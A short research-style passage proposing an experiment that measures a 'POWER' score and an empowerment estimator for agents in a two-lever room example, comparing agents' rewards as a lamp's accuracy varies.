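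Researchers could run the missing experiment in the two-lever example by training agents on many random goals with lamps of different accuracy, leaving the rooms and levers unchanged. The average reward of agents that start at the junction would give a lower limit on the junction's belief POWER, and agents that start outside the doors would show what share of goals favour going there. For uniform rewards and ideal agents, both figures should rise from 1/2 to 2/3 as the lamp becomes more accurate. Researchers could also run an empowerment estimator on the full state and then on the agent's observations to measure how much its score depends on its input.
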